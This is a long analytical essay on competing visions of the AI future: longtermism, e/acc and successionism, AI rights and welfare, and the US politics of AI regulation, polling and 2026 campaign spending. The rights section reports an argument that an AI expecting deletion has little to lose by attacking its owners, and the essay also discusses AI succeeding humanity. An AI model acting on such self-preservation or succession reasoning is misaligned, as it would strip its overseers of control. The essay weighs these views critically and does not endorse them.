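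On this formula, improving the future offers more to gain than preventing extinction whenever the chance of survival is higher than the share of value that survivors would achieve. Someone who accepted the 10% figure for that share but put the risk of extinction at 50%, as Geoffrey Hinton does, would still have nine times as much to gain from improving the future. With Yudkowsky's 95% risk of extinction, preventing extinction would matter about twice as much as improving the future.

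The 10% figure may seem very low. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little animal suffering, and argue that even this could fall far short. If digital minds came to outnumber people, treating them as property could be an enormous wrong. Giving them the vote could put them in charge, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. People might also settle one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy, or fill the galaxy with machines that feel bliss but have no friends and know nothing.

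MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as the product of many factors. A society that scored 80% on each of ten factors would achieve only about 11% of what was possible, whereas averaging would give 80%. Multiplying makes sense for the number of people and how well they live, because the total is zero if either is zero. It is less convincing for the treatment of digital minds and the quality of human friendship, because mistreating digital minds doesn't make human friendship worthless.

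Their definition of value also implies that if a future has 10% of the best future's value, guaranteeing it would be no better than a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that a gamble can be worth hoping for but wrong to choose on other people's behalf. Most people would probably prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to even a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction. MacAskill can answer that people are bad at imagining how good the best futures could be, but this preference could equally show that a world where everyone is happy and free already has most of what matters.

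*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a mostly favourable review, objects that multiplying factors between zero and one, as MacAskill does, can never give a negative result. Humanity could spread suffering animals or mistreated digital minds through space, in which case making it more powerful would do harm. MacAskill takes such futures seriously but expects them to be less common than missed opportunities. The reviewer also doubts that people today can predict the long-term effects of their actions. For example, a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one that AI could later help write.

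MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that work on flourishing may not be able to succeed, so he claims only that it is about as important as preventing catastrophe. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* thinks survival and flourishing would mostly be achieved or missed together, because solving alignment would probably bring a near-best future and failing would kill everyone. If so, separate work on flourishing would add little. But an AI system that obeyed a dictator would be aligned in one sense, and few people would call the result near-best.

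### Viatopia

In *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He doesn't want anyone to choose the best future now, and compares the situation to that of a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will help.

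He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which has a bad record because each generation's perfect society tends to horrify its descendants, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. He argues that solving problems separately doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. But his provisional list of useful conditions includes both material abundance and very low catastrophic risk without ranking them, so viatopia doesn't yet settle that choice either.

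*Mapping Positive Visions* raises another difficulty with the plan to make the world safe first and take irreversible decisions later. Making the world safe may itself require irreversible decisions about global government and who controls AI, so people would have to settle some of the questions before they had studied them.

The first practical proposal in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* is to prevent dictatorship after AGI, which left populists also want. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill urges the movement to work on concentrated power, AI's character and AI welfare as well as safety. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that longtermist promises help private companies pose as the rightful stewards of humanity's future and treat democratic oversight as obsolete. This criticism applies more to an executive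 who uses the far future to justify keeping control than to MacAskill. But viatopia also requires public debate in which better arguments win, and whoever designs that debate will have considerable power.

### Three arguments for succession

*Mapping Positive Visions* leaves out succession because people disagree so strongly about whether it is a positive vision. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of the founding texts of e/acc, treats it as natural. The text comes from the circle around Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. It starts from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and releases more of it. From this it derives a tendency towards life, intelligence and markets, which it counts as a form of intelligence, and it urges people to follow this "will of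 the universe". It expresses no particular loyalty to biological life, and argues that intelligence will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars.

The physics supports much less than this. The theorem behind England's work compares how likely a process is to run forwards with how likely it is to run backwards. The more waste heat a process gives off, the harder it is to reverse. That doesn't show that the future will be the one that wastes energy fastest, or that such a future would contain any intelligence, since a burning oil field also turns useful energy into waste heat very quickly.

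Even if the universe did tend toward some outcome, that wouldn't be a reason to help bring it about. One reader of the *Notes* gives the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body would feed younger living things. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports that supporters, when pressed on this, say it is pointless to fight the universe, though that would also make their help unnecessary.

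Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on teaching machines through reward, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to thermodynamics. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for succession and not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable: no single body governs the world, researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He added that people could choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

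Advocates of a halt hope a treaty will make the first reason false, at least for AI. The last reason is doubtful among people, since physicists don't rule countries, though the gap in intelligence between people and a superintelligence could be much larger than any gap between people. Even if succession is inevitable, it could be a tragedy, as death is.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium Faggella held in New York in September 2025. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could just be a tool, Faggella called him brave for entering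 the room. Faggella's position is more demanding than Sutton's because it excludes a powerful AI with no inner life. This gives him a reason to oppose a careless race to build AI.

In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI safety, warns against confusing handover with "true successionism", which would let AI override human interests. Supporters of handover want AI in charge because they think it would serve those interests better. The two groups might build similar institutions, but they would disagree about when to shut them down.

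The number of successionists in AI companies is unknown. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises a Wall Street Journal essay about some of them, but a few interviews can't show how common the view is. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view might appeal to people who build a technology they fear because it lets them see themselves as the heroes of a good story. The same post says that the belief that "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" serves this purpose more often. Explaining why successionism appeals to people doesn't show that it is false, so the argument for it has to be answered separately.

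### Whether replacement follows

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The value of a life depends on its experiences, abilities or character, and not on its species.
2. AI successors could have far more of these things than people do.
3. Replacing people with AI successors could therefore make the world better.

Many people accept the first premise for animals, and the second could be true. But the conclusion follows only if the successors can't exist alongside humanity. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's energy, so AI minds could leave people the whole planet and still have almost all of that energy. One of the map's minor visions, "stratified utopia", works this way, with recognisably human life near Earth and stranger kinds of value farther out. Successionists can reply that people who stayed in power might forbid the successors or shut them down later,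 but that is a reason to limit human power over AI rather than to end humanity.

**Consciousness.** The case for successors to humanity fails if they feel nothing, unless abilities have value without anyone to enjoy them. The e/acc *Notes* dismiss the worry, claiming that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identifies this as a central point of dispute. Evolution gives some reason to doubt the claim. Plants, which as far as anyone knows feel nothing, make up about 80% of the living matter on Earth by weight of carbon, and animals less than 1%. Plants show that a living thing can capture a great deal of energy without being conscious, though not what would happen among intelligent machines. People also have no reliable test for consciousness. A system trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether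 or not it has any.

**Consent.** Faggella's definition relies on people gladly preferring the successor, but 8.2 billion people will never agree unanimously. Democracies bind minorities to majority decisions about taxes and wars, but few people think a majority may vote to end everyone else's life, even for a better world. Consent would be easier to obtain for a gradual succession in which nobody died early, though companies or governments could still pressure people into agreeing.

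According to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, Google co-founder Larry Page once accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for putting people ahead of digital life. But someone can accept that an AI mind has as much value as a human one and still be loyal to humanity, just as a mother can rescue her own child from a fire before a stranger's without thinking her child is worth more.

The economist Robin Hanson, who argued about the singularity on the Extropians' email list, appeals to this loyalty in support of AI. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he argues that AI systems are literally people's descendants, because they inherit human culture though not DNA, and that living things tend to indulge descendants who differ from them. A reader replied that people care about humanity and the particular people they know, not about descendants as such. Hanson also says that living things are wary of rivals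 who exist alongside them. AI systems will exist alongside people, which would make them rivals as well as descendants.

Partiality toward humans has limits. A mother may rescue her own child before a stranger's, for example, but she may not torture the stranger's child to amuse her own. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, who thinks it is too early to rule out every form of successionism, objects to favouring humans merely because they already exist. That objection is strongest when people use loyalty to humans to excuse cruelty to other minds.

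### What supporters of AI welfare want from the law

Someone can oppose AI succeeding humanity and still think that AI systems may deserve protection. If a model could suffer, a company running a million copies of it could cause harm on a very large scale. Supporters of AI welfare want companies to take this possibility seriously while it remains uncertain. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, recommended that companies assess their models for signs of consciousness and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. In 2025 Anthropic let some versions of Claude end abusive conversations. Legislators could make such voluntary steps mandatory, much as they have required protections for laboratory animals.

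Others want AI systems to have rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over certain harms. Their main reason is human safety. They argue that an AI system that expects its owners to delete it has little to lose by attacking them, while one that can earn and keep money has a reason to keep trading with people. MacAskill also suggests paying AI systems for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them.

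These rights could also shift power away from people. An AI system that worked day and night, spent little and never died could accumulate property indefinitely. Voting rights would be even more dangerous. If AI systems could vote in a city with a million voters, a company could control the election by running two million copies of a model trained to agree. MacAskill doesn't know which rights AI systems should have, and lists granting too few and granting too many as possible catastrophes. He favours explicitly temporary commitments, which would suit this problem well. A law on AI property that expired after ten years would let legislators reconsider once they knew more, provided the AI systems that owned property hadn't become rich enough to block them.

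Several campaigns now demand a ban on AI legal personhood, which would rule out most of Salib and Goldstein's plan. The ban could still allow AI welfare laws, since legislators can forbid cruelty to dogs without giving dogs the right to sue.

### A painless end followed by flourishing minds

Suppose everyone dies painlessly in their sleep tonight, and AI minds that are certainly conscious go on to live long, happy lives in numbers humanity could never have reached. Suppose also that these minds could not have existed alongside people. Someone who judges outcomes only by total happiness has to call this an improvement. The philosopher Peter Singer accepted something close to this when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about aliens who would be happier on Earth than people are. Cowen said he knew no utilitarians who would side with the aliens, and Singer replied that he would.

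Most people would consider it mass murder to kill humanity and replace it with successors, even if the killing were painless. The victims would have had plans and children, and nobody would have asked for their consent. A longtermist can agree, because caring about the quality of the future doesn't require believing that any means of improving it is acceptable. MacAskill says explicitly that his argument doesn't depend on that belief.

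In a gentler version, people freely decide over two centuries to have no more children, and the last of them dies at a great age, well cared for and proud of the AI minds that will carry on. Nobody has killed or deceived anyone, and the AI minds are conscious by assumption, so objections based on killing, consent or doubts about consciousness don't apply. Some people would still think something terrible had happened. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do, from medical research to passing on a tradition, depends for its meaning on other people living after them. Hanson would say that the AI minds could continue those projects. They could probably finish the research, but a family hoping for grandchildren or a congregation hoping to baptise the next generation would have no reason to think that its hopes had come true.

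In practice, nobody could make the assumptions this case requires. People could postpone the decision for a few centuries and still make the same choice if the AI minds turned out to be conscious, but if they went ahead and the minds felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice.

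## What the groups and the public agree on

Successionists, who would let machines replace humanity, have few political allies. Most other groups would oppose this, though their reasons might differ. A bishop might appeal to human dignity, a union leader to workers' rights and a halt advocate to survival, but they could all back the same law without agreeing on why.

Sometimes people agree on a decision but not on the reasons for it, and sometimes they agree on a principle, such as free speech, but not on what it requires in a given case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called both "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article. An agreement on a decision can produce a law at once, though the allies may disagree about the next decision. An agreement on a principle is easier to sign because everyone can put off the argument until somebody tries to apply it.

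People find it easier to agree about harms than about ideals. Extinction, dictatorship, or a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide would be terrible on almost any view of a good future. But people who agree that an outcome is terrible may still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it.

### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill. It passed the House, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Republican opponents worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress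 as opponents, along with 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general.

The vote makes the agreement look broader than it was. Ted Cruz had championed the moratorium and then voted to remove it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. Every Democrat opposed the moratorium, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it, and many of the other Republicans probably saw no point in voting for it once it was sure to fail. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who co-sponsored the amendment to remove it, said the moratorium could let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". But she was willing to override state laws once Congress had passed its own protections for children and privacy. The opponents agreed that states shouldn't lose their laws before Congress had replaced them.

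That was enough to win again in December, when technology companies and the White House's AI adviser tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress in protest, and faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers also sent letters, according to *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had campaigned against the proposal. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) quotes Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceding that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, though he was still looking for others.

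President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws partly without Congress. In his executive order of 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws, much as the moratorium would have done. Finally, he asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, most laws on data-centre infrastructure, and states' own use of AI.

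Those exemptions cover much of what social conservatives and local communities care about, so a bill with them might have split these groups from the unions and safety advocates. But the exemptions applied only to the proposed bill, not to the lawsuits. A few months later the White House opposed child-safety bills in Florida and Utah, which is unlikely to have reassured many conservatives.

No federal statute has overridden state AI laws so far, though pressure may have led one state to weaken its law anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

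The argument has since moved to what a federal law should contain, on which the old allies agree less. In November the bipartisan National Governors Association proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks while states keep protecting consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan prefers "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones alone. If Congress gave companies 30 days to report a safety incident, for example, California's 15-day limit would stand, but the federal limit would replace another state's 60-day limit.

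Federal minimum standards that states could exceed would do little for companies that want one set of rules for the whole country. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion in which an industry representative, the Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia and a privacy advocate all wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed about who should provide it. Fiefia objected even to a three-year limit on state action, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

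### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought together a mixture of people similar to those who had opposed preemption, and tried to get them to say what they supported as well as what they opposed. About 90 people met in New Orleans without knowing who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which reproduces a report from The Verge. They included church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and Trump supporters. Some came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Heritage Foundation, MIRI, PauseAI and Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*.

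The Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on 4 March 2026. It has 33 principles under five themes. Some news reports, including one in Dawn, counted 34, probably because a draft listed the principle on honesty about AI's capabilities twice. The table matches each theme with the people whose concerns it most reflects.

| Theme | Whose concerns it reflects | A question it leaves open |
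|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Halt advocates, who want no superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | How many scientists have to agree, and which public? |
| Avoiding concentration of power | Left populists, who want no monopolies and widely shared prosperity | Should people share through wages, taxes or public ownership, and does this include people abroad? |
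| Protecting the human experience | Social conservatives, who don't want AI to supplant family, friendship and faith | Should parents decide, or the law? |
| Human agency and liberty | Civil libertarians, who want privacy and free speech, and opponents of legal rights for AI | What should happen if somebody builds a system that can suffer? |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | Ethics researchers, consumer groups and bereaved parents, who want companies to answer for harm | Do victims have to prove that the company was careless? |

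The principle against AI personhood includes a requirement that developers not build systems that would deserve to be legal persons, which implies that a machine could deserve that status. Supporters of AI welfare might accept this requirement but reject the rule against granting AI personhood.

Signatories endorse only the "spirit" of the principles, and some attached reservations. Project Liberty Institute wanted more work on the liability and competition provisions. The AFL-CIO's technology arm had reason to add its own statement, since none of the 33 principles protects anyone's job. It said that work is "an essential element of human dignity" and that nobody should treat AI adoption as inevitable.

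By early December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. The individuals include Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The number of organisations is less impressive than it sounds, because the list that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes a photographer and a river club as well as the American Federation of Teachers, and several names appear on it twice.

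The signatories span the political left and right, but their views on how fast AI should develop vary much less. The Future of Life Institute's list of participants in New Orleans includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Leaving the companies out fits the principle that they shouldn't have undue influence over the rules that govern them, and it must have made agreement on liability much easier. It also makes the Declaration weak evidence of what accelerationists and their critics could agree on. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has signed it, but his "humanist superintelligence" was already closer to these principles than his rivals' plans were.

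The text does not mention China, data centres or preemption. Preemption is a surprising omission, since many of these people had worked together to defeat it. The other two omissions are easier to understand, because those topics would have divided them.

The alliance may also depend heavily on its organiser. The Future of Life Institute chose whom to invite, wrote the preamble, and paid for a poll. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the institute would also spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. Unions and churches have large memberships, but it isn't clear that they would keep meeting if the institute stopped inviting them.

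### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

In September the institute brought nearly 300 people to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. The speakers included religious leaders, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Bannon spoke right after Bernie Sanders. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes Sanders calling AI regulation "as American as apple pie" and Bannon promising that citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

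Sanders and Bannon agreed about who had too much power, but Sanders wanted a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which went well beyond the slower development Bannon wanted. Bannon had signed the October 2025 statement calling for a conditional ban, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported. For now, a permanent ban and a conditional ban would stop the same projects.

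The disagreement over China matters sooner. Sanders and Bannon both have to answer the objection that American restraint would give China the lead. Sanders proposes a treaty under which China stops too, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips, technology and knowledge so that it falls too far behind to take advantage of a slowdown. Bannon also wanted to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

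The Assembly did draw attention to a pause on advanced AI. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed one the next day. But Warren had already joined Sanders in opposing preemption, so she was not a convert from the other side.

A smaller attempt at cross-party organising had failed that spring. In March, Humans First brought Trump supporters and progressives together in a New York church hall. One of the organisers had become known through the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate change and had opposed Trump. A month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, the group relaunched itself as "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party. This suggests that sharing a platform for a day is easier than sharing an organisation, though one group's failure doesn't mean the larger alliance will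 fail.

### Cases that would divide the alliance

Suppose researchers convince nearly everyone that a particular superintelligence would be safe. The Declaration's prohibition would then end if the public agreed to lift it. The Future of Life Institute might be satisfied, since this was its own condition. But a union that signed could still object that workers hadn't consented to losing their jobs, and a pastor who signed could object that the system would replace friends and family. Both could cite the Declaration, which also demands democratic support for major changes to work and protection for family bonds.

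A treaty with Beijing would divide the alliance even if it worked. If Trump and Xi agreed to a pause, with Chinese inspectors in American data centres and American inspectors in Chinese ones, MIRI's president and Sanders would probably be delighted. Bannon could hardly accept Chinese inspectors after demanding a complete quarantine. Losing his followers might hurt the alliance, because a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats after November's elections, so they would need at least 11 Republicans.

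Unions are already divided over data centres because the building trades want the construction work. Letting each town decide whether to allow them is the obvious compromise, since it suits Josh Hawley's supporters and fits one of the conditions in Sanders's moratorium. But it would only move the dispute from Washington to hundreds of council meetings, with union members on both sides.

Age checks may be the hardest of these cases because the Declaration's own themes conflict there. Protecting children from AI companions may reduce adults' privacy. Gage reports that child-safety groups including Fairplay and Encode want age checks, while digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation call them an ID checkpoint on the internet. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital-rights group, has joined the free-market Americans for Prosperity in opposing age checks.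 The issue therefore divides people who want to restrain AI companies and allies some of them with people who want fewer regulations.

This has already happened in Florida, where Humans First lobbied for Ron DeSantis's parental-consent bill. According to Spitfire News, the bill's opponents included people against age-verification software and digital IDs. A partial solution is for an outside service to check a user's age and tell the company only whether the person is an adult. This would protect privacy better than uploading a passport to a chatbot, though users would still have to trust the service.

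### What the public says about regulation

Polls by independent organisations and by campaigners both show that most Americans want some regulation of AI. The results are less consistent on what kind of regulation they want. The table includes two older independent polls because their questions about regulation are more direct than those in the independent polls of 2026.

| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
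|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 adults | Which is the greater worry, too much government regulation of AI or too little? | Too much 21%, too little 58% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Should the government maintain rules for AI safety and data security? | Yes 80% |
| Poll released with the superintelligence statement, October 2025 | US adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | Never 30%, only once shown to be safe and controllable 34% |
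| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Strong oversight, or fast and lightly regulated development? | Oversight 80%, speed 10% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 voters | Would you support a data centre near your home? | Oppose 61%, support 14% |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Did AI and data centres weigh heavily on your choice? | Yes, more than half |

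Gallup found little difference between the parties. In a letter opposing preemption, Rep. Matsui's office (2025) cited Gallup figures showing that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans and independents wanted to keep the rules. In September 2026, Hindustan Times reported that eight in ten Americans supported regulation even if it slowed innovation, which is useful wording because it includes a possible drawback.

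The wording of the Future of Life Institute's question strongly favored the institute's own side. One statement combined human control, protected children, strong privacy and accountable companies. The other described fast progress, few heavy rules, safety through engineering and testing, and markets deciding what works. Someone who wanted both protected children and quick medical progress had to choose between them, and the second statement didn't mention cures or cheaper goods. A fairer version might have asked whether people would still want strict limits if they delayed a cancer treatment by five years.

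The institute gives a margin of error of 4.7 points, about what a simple random sample of 435 people would have. That margin accounts for sampling error but not for slanted wording. Among Trump voters, 73% chose the statement about oversight and 14% chose the other one. Better wording would probably narrow that gap, but Gallup's result makes it unlikely that wording explains all of it.

Even if eight in ten people want rules, a majority may not agree on any particular bill. Hindustan Times describes one House bill that would let the Commerce Department suspend models posing an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. Senators from both parties were negotiating another bill, which was thought to let the government ask a court to block a model's release. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted developers to submit models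 to the government for testing. Brad Carson, who helped found an Anthropic-funded group that campaigns for regulation, thinks supporters may have to compromise on whether a bill covers only catastrophic risks or also liability and children's chatbots. Limiting a bill to catastrophic risks would give opponents fewer reasons to vote against it but offer bereaved parents very little.

### Support for a halt

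Support for regulating AI development is poor evidence of support for halting it, but the October 2025 poll measured the two separately. Almost three-quarters of adults wanted strong regulation, and 64% opposed building superhuman AI now, counting both those who would never allow it and those who would wait for proof of safety. The Future of Life Institute got a similar result in February, when 69% agreed and 9% disagreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists thought it safe and the public strongly supported it. The institute organised the statement released with the October poll and donates to Transformer's publisher.

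About two-thirds of the public seems to favour the conditional prohibition that Bannon signed, but only 30% chose "never", which is Sanders's position. If researchers showed that superintelligence was safe and everyone kept to their answer, opposition would fall from 64% to 30%, so successful safety research could end majority support for a halt.

These figures also don't show how many people would accept a pause in training today's most powerful models. Superintelligence is still hypothetical for most people, so banning it would take away nothing they already have. They might answer differently if a pause meant that their employer couldn't buy a better model next year, or that a promising drug took longer to find. The independent polls in the table don't show this either, because their questions were about regulation and data centres.

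### How much voters care

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites NBC's exit poll, which suggests that AI now matters to people when they vote. Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given Congress a mandate to act, though what Congress should do is unclear.

The question combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about their electricity bill, someone afraid of extinction, and an electrician who voted for the candidate promising more construction would all have said yes. People also tend to say an issue matters when an interviewer names it. Gallup's long-running question about the country's most important problem is a stricter test, because people have to think of AI for themselves.

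Annenberg's result doesn't show that people who oppose a nearby data centre want to stop construction everywhere, let alone stop AI. Many people who use chatbots every day would rather not live beside a noisy data centre. Local opposition may still influence elections more than fear of superintelligence does, because residents know which council will vote on the building and when.

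## How each vision turns into political action

Public anger about AI changes policy mainly when organised groups turn it into bills, lawsuits and election campaigns. The table lists what each group wants and how its supporters tend to pursue it.

| Group | End sought | Worst outcome | Who should decide | Likely action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists and the tech right | Abundance, soon | Stagnation, or a cartel that controls AI | Companies and markets | Fight new rules and the candidates who write them |
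| Supporters of national advantage | Their own country or alliance in the lead | A rival sets the terms | National leaders | Restrict exports, speed up at home |
| Frontier developers | A safe transition that they manage | Someone less careful gets there first | Their own experts, within legal limits | Keep building, lobby over the rules |
| Halt advocates | Survival and an open choice about the future | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Governments, through a treaty | Seek a ban, protest |
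| Right populists and social conservatives | Work, family and faith | Comfortable dependence on machines | Parents, churches, towns and states | Defend state laws, reject data centres |
| Left populists and unions | Shared wealth and power | Rule by a rich few | Elected bodies and workers | Attack AI money, tax or part-own the companies |
| AI ethics researchers | Technology that answers to the people it affects | Discrimination and surveillance on a larger scale | Affected communities | Expose harms, oppose particular systems |
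| Normal-technology school | Gradual progress | Governments concentrate AI to avert an imaginary danger | Existing institutions | Advise on ordinary laws and resilience |
| Longtermists | A very good long-run future | An irreversible mistake | Later generations, where possible | Fund research and safety groups |
| Successionists | Worthy successors to humanity | People hold greater minds back | Eventually, those minds | Persuade AI developers, with little campaigning |

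### How fears shape tactics

Halt advocates want a prohibition in place before anyone builds the system. They fear an irreversible loss, so a law that punishes a company afterwards is no use to them.

Accelerationists fear delay, so they can get much of what they want by blocking bills that would slow AI development. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one. A federal law has to get through both chambers of Congress and past the president, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out, and a determined opponent can stop or weaken it at any stage.

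Left populists fear concentrated power. They doubt that rules will last if the industry can pay to replace the politicians who wrote them, so they attack the money as well. For example, Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026) announced a site that follows the spending of Leading the Future, the accelerationists' super PAC. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.)

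People who share a fear or a grievance can still act on it differently. Like MIRI, Dario Amodei fears an irreversible catastrophe, but he expects someone less careful to build superintelligence if Anthropic doesn't, so he asks for a limit on the speed of AI development, while MIRI asks for a ban. Right populists resent rich technology companies as much as the left does, but many of them distrust Washington, so they rely more on states and towns.

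### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of these tactics. Of the four networks that mattered most in the races for Congress, Leading the Future wants a single set of light federal rules, and the other three want stronger rules.

| Network | Main donors | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | At least $54 million | 41 of the 48 candidates it supported won |
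| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Amodei, $1 million | More than $63 million | 10 of the 17 candidates it supported won |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees and unions of teachers and professors | $1.2 million by mid-October against candidates Leading the Future supported | All 5 general-election candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | $4 million announced | All 6 candidates it opposed lost |

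The totals for the two largest networks come from NDTV Profit, and Public First supplied its own figure. By 6 November, federal filings showed a much smaller sum, $72.3 million from all AI-focused super PACs combined, according to Gage. The larger totals probably include state races and other costs that these filings leave out. Leading the Future had also passed $47 million to other committees by mid-October, and Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* warns that counting both the transfer and the recipient's use of it would count the same money twice.

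Anthropic barred Public First from spending the company's gifts on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for lobbying can free up other donations for campaigns.

Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats, so it is misleading to compare its candidates' 85% win rate with the 59% for Public First's. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, also mostly chose safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Shortly before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

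By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. The most expensive was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The network spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million there, depending on the source, to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, had called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future did better in a contested House race in Florida, where Democrat Jared Moskowitz beat a Republican whom Public First supported. Gage leaves that race out of the count because Leading the Future spent its money on Moskowitz in the primaries.

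### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, which makes AI companies publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Groups that favour regulation spent $21.3 million to support him, including $15 million from Public First's network. He lost to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%.

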